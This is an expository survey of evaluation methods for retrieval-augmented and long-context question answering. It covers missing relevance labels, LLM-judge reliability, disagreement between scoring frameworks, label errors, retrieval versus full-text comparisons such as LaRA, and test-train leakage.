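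The number of good passages that annotators find depends on how widely they look. In DuReader-retrieval, a Chinese dataset, they found an average of 2.57 per training question among the top five results from the Baidu search engine. For the development questions, the organisers pooled results from more and stronger retrievers, and the average rose to 4.93.

Ban and colleagues pooled the top ten passages from each of 25 retrievers for 3,657 questions from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and five other sets. This gave about 81 different passages per question, and a language model discarded the obvious mismatches. Two copies of Llama 3.3 then debated each remaining passage, one initially arguing that it was relevant and the other that it was not. If they agreed within two rounds, their label stood. Otherwise, three crowdworkers read the debate and voted. The process added 29,824 relevant passages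 to the original 6,976, raising the average from about two per question to about ten.

Some of the new labels must be wrong. On 700 test pairs that experts had labelled, the procedure correctly classified 98.4% of relevant passages and 91.8% of irrelevant ones. Most passages in the pool are irrelevant, so if those rates held across the pool, roughly a quarter of the new labels would be wrong. There would still be about three times as many correctly labelled new relevant passages as original ones.

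The relabelling changed the rank of 20 of the 25 retrievers. On average, 17.1% of the passages in a retriever's top ten were false negatives, ranging from 6.5% for the early dense retriever Contriever to 22.3% for a system that used a language model to expand the query before a BM25 search. Hit@10 rose from 0.42 to 0.65 for BM25 without query expansion, but only from 0.76 to 0.87 for the strong dense retriever Arctic. A strong retriever usually already has a labelled passage in its top ten, so finding another good one adds nothing to Hit@10.

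Under the new labels, the retriever and the generator both succeeded or both failed on 84% of questions, up from 70% under the old ones. Some correct answers that had seemed to come from the model's memory had therefore come from relevant passages that the old labels had missed.

### Refusing to answer when the label is missing

Missing labels do more damage when a benchmark also tests whether a system declines to answer for lack of evidence. One shortcut is to assume that the retrieved text lacks the answer whenever it contains no labelled document. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested this assumption on 858 conversational questions from the RECOR dataset, using four retrievers of increasing strength. Among the contexts with no labelled document, a language model found the answer in 28% for the weakest retriever and in 45%, 68% and 72% for the successively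 stronger ones. Under this assumption, a system loses the point for answering correctly from one of these contexts and gains it for refusing.

In one of their examples, the question is why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retrieved document explains that the meter uses an enzyme specific to glucose. That passage is copied word for word from the document labelled relevant, but the dataset lists the retrieved document as irrelevant.

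Kochergin and Konovalov tested whether the judging model was too generous to documents on the right topic by giving the contexts to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and having it answer the questions. Qwen3-4B was right 62–67% of the time when the judge had found the answer despite the missing label, and 23–30% of the time when it had found no answer. Without documents, Qwen3-4B was right 1% of the time, mostly because it refused to answer, as instructed. A check that doesn't use a judge also suggests that some contexts contain the answer despite the missing label. With the third retriever, 16.4% of the contexts without a labelled document contained a near-copy of one.

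With the third retriever, 41% of the overlooked answers were in distractors, documents that the dataset's builders had collected as plausible but wrong results for the same question. A benchmark of this kind can therefore penalise a system for using a distractor that answers the question. The effect is smaller in MTRAG, another conversational benchmark, which human annotators labelled. There the share of unlabelled contexts that lacked the answer fell from 72% to 50% as the retrievers improved.

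### Written answers: CLAPNQ and RAGChecker

The simplest reference answer is a short string, sometimes with a list of aliases, such as "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy". Many questions need a longer answer, and current models usually answer in sentences. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of longer answers that people wrote for questions from Natural Questions.

1. They selected questions for which the original annotators had marked a whole paragraph as the answer but no short string inside it. They kept paragraphs of more than five sentences, which left 12,657 training questions and 384 development questions.
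2. One of seven in-house annotators ticked the sentences that answered the question and combined them into a concise answer. Copying was allowed, and a question took about five minutes.
3. If the chosen sentences were not next to each other, a second annotator reviewed the answer and could change it. Only questions that at least two people had worked on went into the final set, which left 2,555.
4. The team added 2,391 questions that the original annotators had found unanswerable, and paired each with a random passage from its Wikipedia page.
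5. The search corpus consists of 178,891 passages from the 4,293 Wikipedia pages behind these questions.

The reference answers average 57 words, about a third of the length of the passage. Each is based on one passage, although other passages often answer the question too. For 50 of the questions, Rosenthal and colleagues had annotators read the top three retrieved passages. Of the 40 answerable questions, 26 had more than one relevant passage among these and four had none. Five of the ten questions labelled unanswerable also had a relevant passage. A system can therefore give a good answer that differs from the reference because it used a different passage.

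*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) converted existing datasets into a benchmark of 4,162 questions in ten domains. For seven of the domains, GPT-4 received each question with its short human answers and the passages they came from, merged them into one long answer, and listed the passages it had used. A separate program split each long answer into claims and checked each claim against those passages. Ru and colleagues discarded any answer with an unsupported claim and, in most domains, sampled 500 of the rest.

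This check can catch invented facts, but not facts that GPT-4 left out or mistakes in the original short answer. The results may also favour questions that GPT-4 could easily expand. The other three domains already had long answers, and one of them is the CLAPNQ development set. A finding that holds on Natural Questions, CLAPNQ and RAGChecker's Wikipedia domain therefore rests on only one independent source of questions.

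Ru and colleagues also reduced two of the corpora because each had more than a million documents. For the biomedical questions, they kept the labelled documents and the top 400 results of a BM25 search for each question. BM25 ranked all the omitted documents low, but a dense retriever might have wrongly selected some of them.

### Lists of nuggets

TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation supplies lists of nuggets, the facts that a good answer should contain. The score for an answer is

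$$\text{nugget coverage} = \frac{\text{nuggets present in the answer}}{\text{nuggets on the list}}$$

Some marking programs count a nugget only if the answer also cites a document that contains it.

Generating and marking long answers is expensive, so it would help if the quality of the search results alone could predict nugget coverage. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested this by feeding the results of 15 retrieval set-ups into several answer-writing pipelines, using 55 questions from the TREC track and 19 report-writing tasks from another TREC track, NeuCLIR. It scored the search results with a measure that credits each passage for its nuggets and gives less credit for nuggets that higher-ranked passages already contain.

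For individual questions, this score's correlation with nugget coverage ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For an ordinary relevance score, which ignores nuggets, the correlation ranged from -0.02 to 0.14 on the report tasks. It was higher on the TREC questions (0.29 to 0.35), which are short enough that one good document often covers the answer.

Averaged over all questions, the correlation depended on the pipeline. On the report tasks, it was 0.81 for a pipeline that searched once, 0.49 for one that sent three queries and 0.29 for one that kept searching to fill gaps. A system that can search again with a better query depends less on its first results. But on the TREC questions, a pipeline that sent ten queries had the highest correlation (0.87). Each figure is based on only 15 set-ups, so the 0.29 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere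 from slightly negative to about 0.7.

TREC had never recorded which documents contained which nuggets, so Samuel and colleagues used a language model, Llama 70B, to decide. Of the documents in which it found a nugget, TREC's assessors had judged 69% relevant. It found a nugget in 90% of the documents they had judged relevant. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the same model family wrote the answers and helped to mark them.

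### Marking: word matching and LLM judges

Exact match works only as well as the list of accepted answers. It almost never accepts a correct answer written as a full sentence. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu therefore reviewed every mismatch by hand when they used exact match to decide whether a model had answered from a given passage.

Word-overlap measures are less strict, but they can give bad answers high scores. Rosenthal and colleagues scored CLAPNQ answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Copying the whole reference passage scored 49.2, while GPT-4, given the same passage, scored 33.4. Newer models may score higher than GPT-4 did in these 2024 results, but copying the passage would still score 49.2.

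Ru and colleagues compared several measures with human preferences. Two annotators each judged 280 pairs of answers, and their overall preferences had a correlation of 0.70 with each other. The correlation with human preferences was 0.35 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, 0.43 for ROUGE-L, and 0.62 for Ru and colleagues' own method, in which a language model checks the answer claim by claim. The last figure may be too high, because the annotators saw critiques written by GPT-4 while deciding.

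Language models used as judges can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the task. When Ban and colleagues used Llama 3.3 alone to judge whether passages supported an answer, it correctly classified 97.5% of the relevant passages but only 50.2% of the irrelevant ones. Kochergin and Konovalov gave their judges documents retrieved for a different conversation. Four small models accepted 7% to 31% of these as sufficient, while the larger Qwen3-14B accepted none.

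With multi-hop questions, the main error is that LLM judges miss relevant passages. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu gave GPT-4.1 a question, its reference answer and one passage at a time. It recognised 54% of the relevant passages in HotpotQA and 41% in MuSiQue. If a question asks when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, a judge can reject the passage that names the singer because it doesn't give a date of birth. When GPT-4.1 was also given the other retrieved passages, the figures rose to 76% and 52%.

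Because of these differences, the choice of judge affects the score. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, asks researchers to report the judge model and its provider with every result.

### Twenty frameworks on the same 200 samples

Many researchers use a ready-made evaluation framework instead of writing their own marking rules. Neloy and Islam (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, applied 20 such frameworks to the same 200 samples, each with a question, a context and an answer. The samples came from three domains in RAGBench, a collection of existing datasets. Since every framework marked the same material, differences between their scores can't come from the questions or the systems.

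Neloy and Islam measured the disagreement with Cochran's Q, a statistic that grows as results differ by more than chance would explain. They then converted it to I², the share of the variation that is not due to sampling noise:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (n - 1)}{Q} = \frac{10{,}055.63 - 19}{10{,}055.63} = 99.81\%$$

where n is the number of frameworks. This shows that the frameworks give different average scores, which would also happen if they agreed about which answers were good but some marked more harshly. The correlations are more serious because harshness doesn't affect them. Between pairs of frameworks they ranged from -0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. With a correlation of 0.21, one framework's scores account for about 4% of the variation in the other's.

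The frameworks formed three clusters. The mean correlation between frameworks was 0.55 in the cluster based on LLM judges, 0.63 in a mixed cluster, and 0.01 among the remaining five, which included BERTScore and RAGChecker. Some disagreement is expected, since BERTScore measures similarity to a reference text while other frameworks check whether the context supports the answer. But papers often report these numbers under similar names, such as "faithfulness". When Neloy and Islam combined the verdicts of the three clusters, 92.5% of the samples were contested, and only 6% had answers that were unanimously judged faithful.

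Scores from papers that used different frameworks are therefore not comparable, even on the same questions. To compare two systems, a researcher has to mark both sets of answers with the same framework and the same judge model. Even then, the winner may depend on the framework, so a result is stronger evidence if it holds under frameworks from different clusters.

### How often are the labels themselves wrong?

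In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) drew 250 questions from each of three older sets, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP (a reading test that involves arithmetic). They had several language models answer every question and inspected each one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or badly written.

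Two newer datasets include audits by their own creators. *ListQA* (2026) covers questions whose answers are lists, and *VersionRAG* (2025) covers questions about documents that exist in several versions.

| Questions | Checked | Problems found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP | 750 | 16 wrong answers (2%); 193 unusable questions (26%) | Vendrow and colleagues |
| ListQA | 481 | 8 errors (1.7%) | *ListQA* |
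| VersionRAG's software and legal questions | 120 | 2 wrong answers (1.7%) | *VersionRAG* |

The first row is a minimum, because the team did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference. Most of the unusable questions were too open-ended for every acceptable answer to be listed. Others arose because crowdworkers made SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones, which produced questions such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

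The last two rows have wide margins of error, and VersionRAG's true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.9%. None of the three audits covers MuSiQue or Natural Questions. The nearest evidence for Natural Questions is the small check of CLAPNQ.

Some corrections give no error rate. For *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, researchers checked only the questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong. This finds mistakes efficiently but misses any among the questions the system got right. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) has the same limitation. It identified faults during error analysis, then revised the answers to a small set of questions by hand. Some reference answers had no support in the documents, and some correct answers were missing from the list.

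A wrong reference answer usually lowers every good system's score by the same amount. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that answers 90% of questions correctly scores about 88%, and its rivals drop by a similar amount. Such errors matter most when scores are near the top of the scale. For most of the 15 benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues examined, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to faulty labels or questions.

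Large collections are impossible to check in full. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test on internal company documents, corrects its labels during scoring when a system finds better evidence. The labels improve with use, but old scores may no longer be comparable with new ones unless someone rescores the old answers.

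## What changes when the context is long?

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the generator a few passages. Long-context benchmarks give it one or more whole documents, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Many models now have a context window (the most text they can take in at once) of at least 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. If the documents fit, a builder can drop the retriever and give the model everything. Researchers mainly use long-context benchmarks to test whether this works better than retrieval. Strong models usually do better with the full text and weak models with retrieved passages, but the choice of questions can reverse either result.

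A question about a long document can still be easy. Suppose a 400-page county history gives the date of the Hallam ferry's last crossing in one sentence. "When did the ferry last cross?" can be answered from that sentence alone, and a longer book would only add irrelevant text. Answering "How many of the county's ferries closed before the road bridges opened?" requires facts from all over the book, and a retriever that returns ten passages will probably miss some. Many long-context benchmarks consist largely of questions like the first.

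### Questions about one long document

The simplest long-context test pairs a book or article with questions about it. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) used three datasets of this kind.

| Dataset | Texts | Questions | Length of a text | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (development set) | 115 articles and stories | 2,086 | 2,000 to 8,000 tokens | multiple choice |
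| NarrativeQA (test set) | 355 books and film scripts | 10,557 | 57,000 tokens on average | short free text |
| InfiniteBench, English multiple choice | 58 novels | 229 | 184,000 tokens on average | multiple choice |

NarrativeQA's questions are meant to require understanding the story, not just matching words. InfiniteBench replaces the names of key characters to stop models from answering from memory. It has only 229 multiple-choice questions, so a two-point lead on them amounts to about five questions.

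In all three datasets, the system is given the document that contains the answer. They therefore test whether it can find and understand a passage within that document, but not whether it can find the right document in a collection.

### Several retrieved documents: Long2RAG

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Long-Context & Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Key Point Recall*, built Long2RAG, a benchmark in which the generator receives five web documents per question and writes a long answer. They started from questions that Reddit users had asked, and used GPT-4 Turbo and manual selection to narrow these to 91 seeds. Models might have memorised the originals, so GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions from the seeds. People kept seven for each combination of ten domains and eight question categories, such as factual, comparative and predictive. GPT-4 Turbo then split each question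 into sub-questions for two search services, and a reranking model kept the five most relevant pages, which average 2,444 words each.

Next, GPT-4 Turbo listed candidate key points (facts that a complete answer needs) from the documents. A scoring program removed the weakest candidates, and four annotators checked the rest. Qi and colleagues judged only two annotators' work good enough to use, which reduced the benchmark from 560 questions to 280. Those two rejected 44% of the remaining candidates, leaving 2,055 key points, or about seven per question. They agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

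Key point recall is nugget coverage averaged over questions, with the key points as the nuggets. But the key points come from the same five documents that the generator receives, so the score measures how much of the supplied text a model uses. Omitting an important fact that the search missed does not lower a model's score.

Key point recall also doesn't penalise errors or padding. The prompt asks models to include as many important points as possible, and for some models the score rose almost in proportion to the length of the answer. GPT-4o scored higher than the much smaller Phi-3-mini on recall (0.579 to 0.434) but slightly lower on precision (0.323 to 0.337).

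In these 2024 results, scores generally fell as the five documents got longer. Shortening the documents didn't help. GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.579 to between 0.549 and 0.568 when Qi and colleagues truncated them, and to 0.342 when it received summaries instead. However, the comparison favours full text because the key points came from the full documents, so shortening a document could remove key points but not add any.

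### Padding and planted facts

Another method lengthens a short item by adding irrelevant documents. The question stays the same, so researchers can measure the effect of length separately. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* did this with QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about research papers on language processing, by placing each paper among ten others. Many questions, such as "What evaluation metrics were used?", made no sense without their paper, so the researchers added an author's name or a few words of the title to them. Multi-hop sets that already include distractors can be lengthened in the same way.

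Padding of this kind rarely bears on the question, and ten unrelated papers don't change the meaning of an eleventh. In a real report or novel, by contrast, names and events recur throughout, and a later chapter may qualify an earlier one.

In planted-fact tests, also called needle-in-a-haystack tests, a researcher inserts a sentence into a long filler text and asks a model about it. In the simplest version, the question repeats the words of the sentence, so a text search would find it. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the shared words. One planted line says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat Brandade. The model has to know that Brandade is made with fish.

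The table shows results on such questions from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, with the full text supplied. A million characters is roughly 260,000 tokens.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 81% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 56% | 38% | 38% |

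Each figure is based on 16 trials, so a single answer changes a score by about six percentage points, and the changes in Gemini 3 Flash's scores may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decline is too large to be due to chance. When the question needed no knowledge about a particular dish, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in every trial at every context length.

In a second test, the researchers planted two facts among tens of thousands of unrelated one-line facts. For example, to name the wearable that a Mumbai company launched, a model might need one line stating that the company launched a product called FitBand and another stating that it is based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length up to a million characters. Tests like this can still identify weak models but no longer separate the strongest ones.

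Planted-fact tests can also measure position effects, because researchers can put the same sentence at the beginning, middle or end of the text and compare the results. Models often do worst when the answer is near the middle. Benchmarks built from real documents can hide this weakness if their questions concentrate on the beginning and end. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's questions did this when they gave it complete documents, which is one reason they built their benchmark, LaRA, differently.

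### Why early comparisons disagreed

*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval with full-text reading after earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. One found retrieval better on traditional question-answering datasets. Another found full text better in almost every setting, but a third then found retrieval better on the benchmark the second had used. *LaRA* attributes most of this disagreement to the benchmarks.

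Some texts were too short to compare retrieval with reading the full text. Texts in QuALITY average 6,592 tokens, while a typical retriever returns 5 to 20 chunks of 300 to 600 tokens each. At the upper end that is 12,000 tokens, so the retrieval system receives as much text as the full-text system. Models had also seen some of the texts in training.

InfiniteBench's novels have the opposite problem. Most models in these comparisons accepted at most 128,000 tokens, and the standard procedure cut out the middle of any longer book, sometimes removing the answer. Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model. They split each overlong book into parts that fitted, asked the model the question once for each part, let it decline when a part lacked the answer, and chose the final answer by vote. Qwen's score on the multiple-choice questions rose from 67.7% to 87.9%,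 compared with 76.0% for the much larger GPT-4o under the standard procedure. Some character names were also replaced inconsistently, so a question could mention a character who doesn't appear in the book.

Word-overlap scoring can also give low marks to correct answers that are longer than the reference. If the reference answer is "Allyson Kalia" and a model replies with a sentence naming her as the person convicted of a murder, the F1 is only about 0.3. On InfiniteBench's English free-text questions, GPT-4o scored 31.5 by the automatic measure and 82.9 when a language model marked the same task.

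### How LaRA was built and what it found

LaRA has 2,326 cases based on novels, company reports and research papers. Li and colleagues chose texts just under two common context limits, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, to avoid truncation. They used company reports and papers from 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen them. For the novels, GPT-4o replaced the characters' names and wrote questions using the new ones.

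The questions cover four tasks. Location questions ask for something stated in one place, reasoning questions need an inference or a calculation, and comparison questions need information from two parts of the text. The fourth task, which Li and colleagues call hallucination detection, asks about things the text doesn't mention, and the right response is to say so. People wrote seed questions, GPT-4o produced more like them, and people checked samples until enough passed.

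GPT-4o generated each location or reasoning question from a single segment of about 10,000 tokens. This spread the answers evenly through each document, but it also means that each answer lies within one segment, however long the document is. Comparison questions need two segments. LaRA therefore has no questions like the one about all the county's ferries, for which a retriever would need to collect facts from many places.

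Li and colleagues tested 11 models both with the full text and with five retrieved chunks of 600 tokens. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed closely with human markers on a sample (kappas of 0.90 to 0.98). The table shows the average lead of full text over retrieval in percentage points, so a negative number means retrieval did better.

| Task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +0.1 | −5.3 |
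| Reasoning | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparison | +15.2 | +14.3 |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | −10.4 | −22.4 |
| Average of the four tasks | +2.4 | −3.7 |

On average, models score higher with retrieval than with the full text once documents are long enough, but much of that lead comes from one model. With 128,000-token documents, Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 15.2% on full texts and 53.3% with retrieval. Excluding that model shrinks retrieval's average lead from 3.7 points to 0.2. The three strongest models at that length, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all scored 7 to 10 points higher with the full text.

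The winner also depends on the mix of questions. If a share *w* of the questions is unanswerable, the overall lead of full text is

$$\text{lead} = (1 - w)\,a + w\,b$$

where *a* is its average lead on the other three tasks and *b* its lead on unanswerable questions. At 128,000 tokens the table gives *a* = 2.6 and *b* = −22.4, so the two methods tie when *w* is about 10%. LaRA gives the four tasks equal weight, which makes *w* 25%. For GPT-4o alone, *a* is 12.8 and *b* is −11.0, and retrieval wins only if more than 54% of the questions are unanswerable. A company whose users nearly always ask about things in the documents could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from LaRA's average.

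When models read the full text, their accuracy fell if the answer was near the middle of the document, especially for weaker models such as Qwen 2.5-7B. The retrieval systems' accuracy showed no clear relationship to the answer's position.

### The same comparison with newer models

In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the LaRA comparison with newer models, mostly Qwen3, and scored answers on a scale up to 4. They also used LongBench v2, whose questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models in the table answered without a separate reasoning stage.

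| Model | LaRA, full text | LaRA, retrieval | LongBench v2, full text | LongBench v2, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.70 | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 2.98 | 3.13 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 3.46 | 3.32 | 47% | 46% |
| Qwen-Max | 3.36 | 3.20 | 48% | 44% |

On LaRA, the smaller models did better with retrieval and the larger ones with full text, as in 2025. On LongBench v2, even the 8-billion-parameter model did better with full text. The averages also don't show how often the choice makes no difference. For the 235-billion-parameter model, retrieval still did at least as well as full text on 66% of LaRA questions.

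Two other papers, each testing its own system, reached opposite conclusions. *UNREAL* (2026), which uses a language model to pick out relevant chunks, found that full-text accuracy dropped sharply with length on NoLiMa (up to 128,000 tokens) and LV-Eval (up to 256,000 words), while retrieval methods held up much better. *LongR* (2026) trained a model to consult evidence while reading the full text, and this model beat both one-shot and repeated retrieval on LongBench v2. The paper argues that passages resembling the question can leave out the context needed to connect the evidence.

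Both findings are plausible, since the tests differ so much. NoLiMa hides one sentence in filler, so discarding most of the text removes only distractions. LongBench v2 asks for conclusions drawn from the text, so a discarded passage may matter. But each paper tested its method on material that suits it, so each result is weak evidence about retrieval in general.

### Simple retrieval against multistage pipelines

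Laitenberger and colleagues asked how elaborate retrieval needs to be, comparing two multistage systems, ReadAgent and RAPTOR, with simpler ones on QuALITY, NarrativeQA and InfiniteBench. ReadAgent uses a language model to divide the text into pages, summarise each page, and then choose which pages to reread for a question. RAPTOR groups related chunks, summarises each group, and repeats this to build a tree of summaries from which it retrieves.

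Their main baseline, DOS RAG, does not summarise the text. It ranks chunks of at most 100 tokens by similarity to the question, takes as many as fit a fixed budget, and puts them back in their original order. A second baseline does the same but leaves the chunks in order of similarity. Giving every method the same range of budgets, from 1,500 to 40,000 tokens, was important because a system that reads more text has an advantage unrelated to its design.

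DOS RAG matched or beat both multistage systems on all three datasets. On InfiniteBench, with GPT-4o as the generator and 30,000 tokens, it scored 93.1%, against 87.8% for the version that kept similarity order, a gap of about 12 questions. On NarrativeQA, with GPT-4o-mini, it beat ReadAgent while using a third as many tokens. Restoring the document order probably helps because a long list of shuffled fragments makes a story hard to follow, and the benefit grew with the token budget. RAPTOR did worse than the similarity-order baseline, which is the same system without the summaries, so the summaries seem to have hurt its performance.

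Laitenberger and colleagues compared these systems with full-text reading only on QuALITY, where full-text reading scored highest, at 91.2%. QuALITY's documents are short enough to fit whole within the largest budgets. The results are good evidence against needless complexity in question answering over a single document. They are much weaker evidence on whether to retrieve at all, and they don't cover questions that need several documents.

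### Finding one fact and finding all of them

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* used 2,255 questions from MultiHop-RAG, a set based on 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. The ten highest-ranked passages contained at least one necessary fact for 82% of the questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%.

A simple calculation shows why the two figures are so far apart. Suppose a retriever has a 50% chance of finding each fact, independently of the others. For a question that needs three facts,

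$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%, \qquad P(\text{all}) = 0.5^3 = 12.5\%$$

A retriever can therefore look good on single-hop questions and still rarely supply everything that a multi-hop question needs.

The researchers then tested generators on 50 sampled questions in the two set-ups described earlier, guaranteed evidence and full search. With ten retrieved passages and instructions to cite evidence, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, against 86% with guaranteed evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48% against 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash 44% against 78%. Without the citation requirement, and with 200 passages, the gaps shrank to 4, 0 and 10 points. On 50 questions, gaps that small could be due to chance.

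However, the models sometimes answered correctly even when retrieval missed some of the labelled evidence. In this sample, the top ten passages contained every labelled fact for 28% of the questions, yet the three models answered 44% to 60% correctly. In those cases they must have used unlabelled passages, remembered the facts or guessed.

The padded QASPER questions allow a fairer test because both methods drew on the same 11 papers. On 38 answerable questions, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* found that full text scored higher than retrieval for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 with the full papers and 0.57 with the better of two retrieval set-ups. But the retrieval set-ups supplied only three paragraphs per question, so the test compares a very small amount of text with a very large one.

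When the researchers included 12 unanswerable questions, the two methods looked roughly equal. The retrieval systems often failed to find the evidence and refused to answer, which hurt them on answerable questions but counted as correct on unanswerable ones. The same effect may explain part of retrieval's lead on LaRA's unanswerable questions, because a system that is given little of a document will more often answer that the information isn't there.

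A small change to the index recovered much of the loss. Many passages from a research paper never mention its title or authors, so a retriever can't connect them with a question about "the paper by Smith et al." The researchers added each paper's title to its passages before indexing, then searched about 280 papers for evidence on 200 questions. The share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. GPT-5's score on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 when it read the 11 papers in full. Reranking or combining word matching with dense retrieval might have narrowed the gap further, but the researchers tested neither. The study's title therefore fairly describes one retriever's failures, but retrieval in general may do better.

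### Agents that search the text themselves

A model can now choose which parts of a long text to read, instead of reading everything or relying on what a retriever returns. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents InfiniteBench's novels as files and let them decide what to open. One agent searched each book for the names in the question and read only the matching passages. In five of six comparisons across two models, an agent with the plain file beat a conventional system with retrieval and reranking.

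InfiniteBench's English multiple-choice questions now have scores from several set-ups.

| Source | Model | Text supplied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | novel, with the middle removed if too long | 76.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B | whole novel in parts, with a vote | 87.9% |
| Laitenberger and colleagues | GPT-4o | 30,000 tokens of passages in book order | 93.1% |
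| He and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | passages from retrieval with reranking | 76.3% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | novel as a file for the agent to search | 88.5% |

GPT-4o's score differs by 17 points between two ways of supplying the same books. Retrieval produced both the best result in the table and one of the two worst, so testing a single retrieval set-up can't show whether retrieval works on these questions. Models may also remember the novels, which would raise any of these scores. The 93.1% score came from passages totalling about a sixth of an average novel, which suggests that most of the questions don't require reading the whole book.

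The agents' advantage disappeared as the collection grew. He and colleagues put 5, 10 or 20 novels in one folder and asked questions about one novel at a time. On English free-text questions, GPT-5.4-mini with plain files scored 74% with one book, 66% with five, 58% with ten and 26% with twenty. Giving the agent an index with a short description of each chapter raised the twenty-book score to 46%, but made almost no difference with one book. Twenty such novels come to nearly four million tokens, more than any of these models can read at once, so some form of search is unavoidable at that size.

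## How many of the questions can a model answer without the documents?

A benchmark can test retrieval only on questions that the model can't already answer. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash samples of 70 to 100 questions from three popular sets, without any documents. The models correctly answered 31% to 63% of the questions from two multi-hop sets and 75% to 82% of those from QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

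### Test questions that repeat training questions

Before large language models, developers usually trained a question-answering system on a benchmark's training questions and scored it on the test questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked whether the test questions repeated the training questions. They examined NQ-open, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (a set of 5,810 search queries with answers from a public database).

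A program looked for each test answer among the training answers. People had to find the repeated questions, because none was an exact copy. Three annotators compared each of 1,000 test questions per set with up to 50 training questions that had a similar answer. They counted a repeat if the two questions had the same meaning and the same answer. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" matches the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". In a sample of 100 repeats, 81 differed by only a word or two.

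The last four columns of the table give the exact match of the original 2020 RAG system.

| Test set | Answer is in training set | Question is in training set | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 63.6% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | 56.8% | 82.7% | 54.7% | 29.2% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | 45.5% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 21.1% |

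The overlap arises because the datasets' creators collected all the questions before splitting them at random, so popular questions ended up on both sides of the split. Repetition probably doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy. Common answers, such as countries and public figures, are likely to be in the training set, so the answers in the last column are rarer and harder.

Systems without retrieval depended on repetition even more. BART, a language model that the team trained to answer from memory, scored 67.6% on repeated NQ-open questions and 0.8% when neither the question nor its answer was repeated. A program that returned the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7% on the whole test, compared with BART's 26.5%.

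These systems are obsolete, but the overlap still favours any retriever or search agent trained and tested on these sets. The problem is wider for a large language model, because its training data may include both the test questions and the Wikipedia articles that answer them.

### Closed-book accuracy of large models

Knowledge leakage can occur because the model was trained on the benchmark item itself or because it learned the fact elsewhere. Closed-book accuracy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

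*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models without documents. Exact-match scores ranged from 26% to 41% on HotpotQA, from 23% to 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 7% to 27% on MuSiQue. GPT-4o had the highest score on each set, tying with Phi-4 on 2WikiMultihopQA. MuSiQue's creators discarded facts that the models of 2021 could recall, which is consistent with its lower scores.

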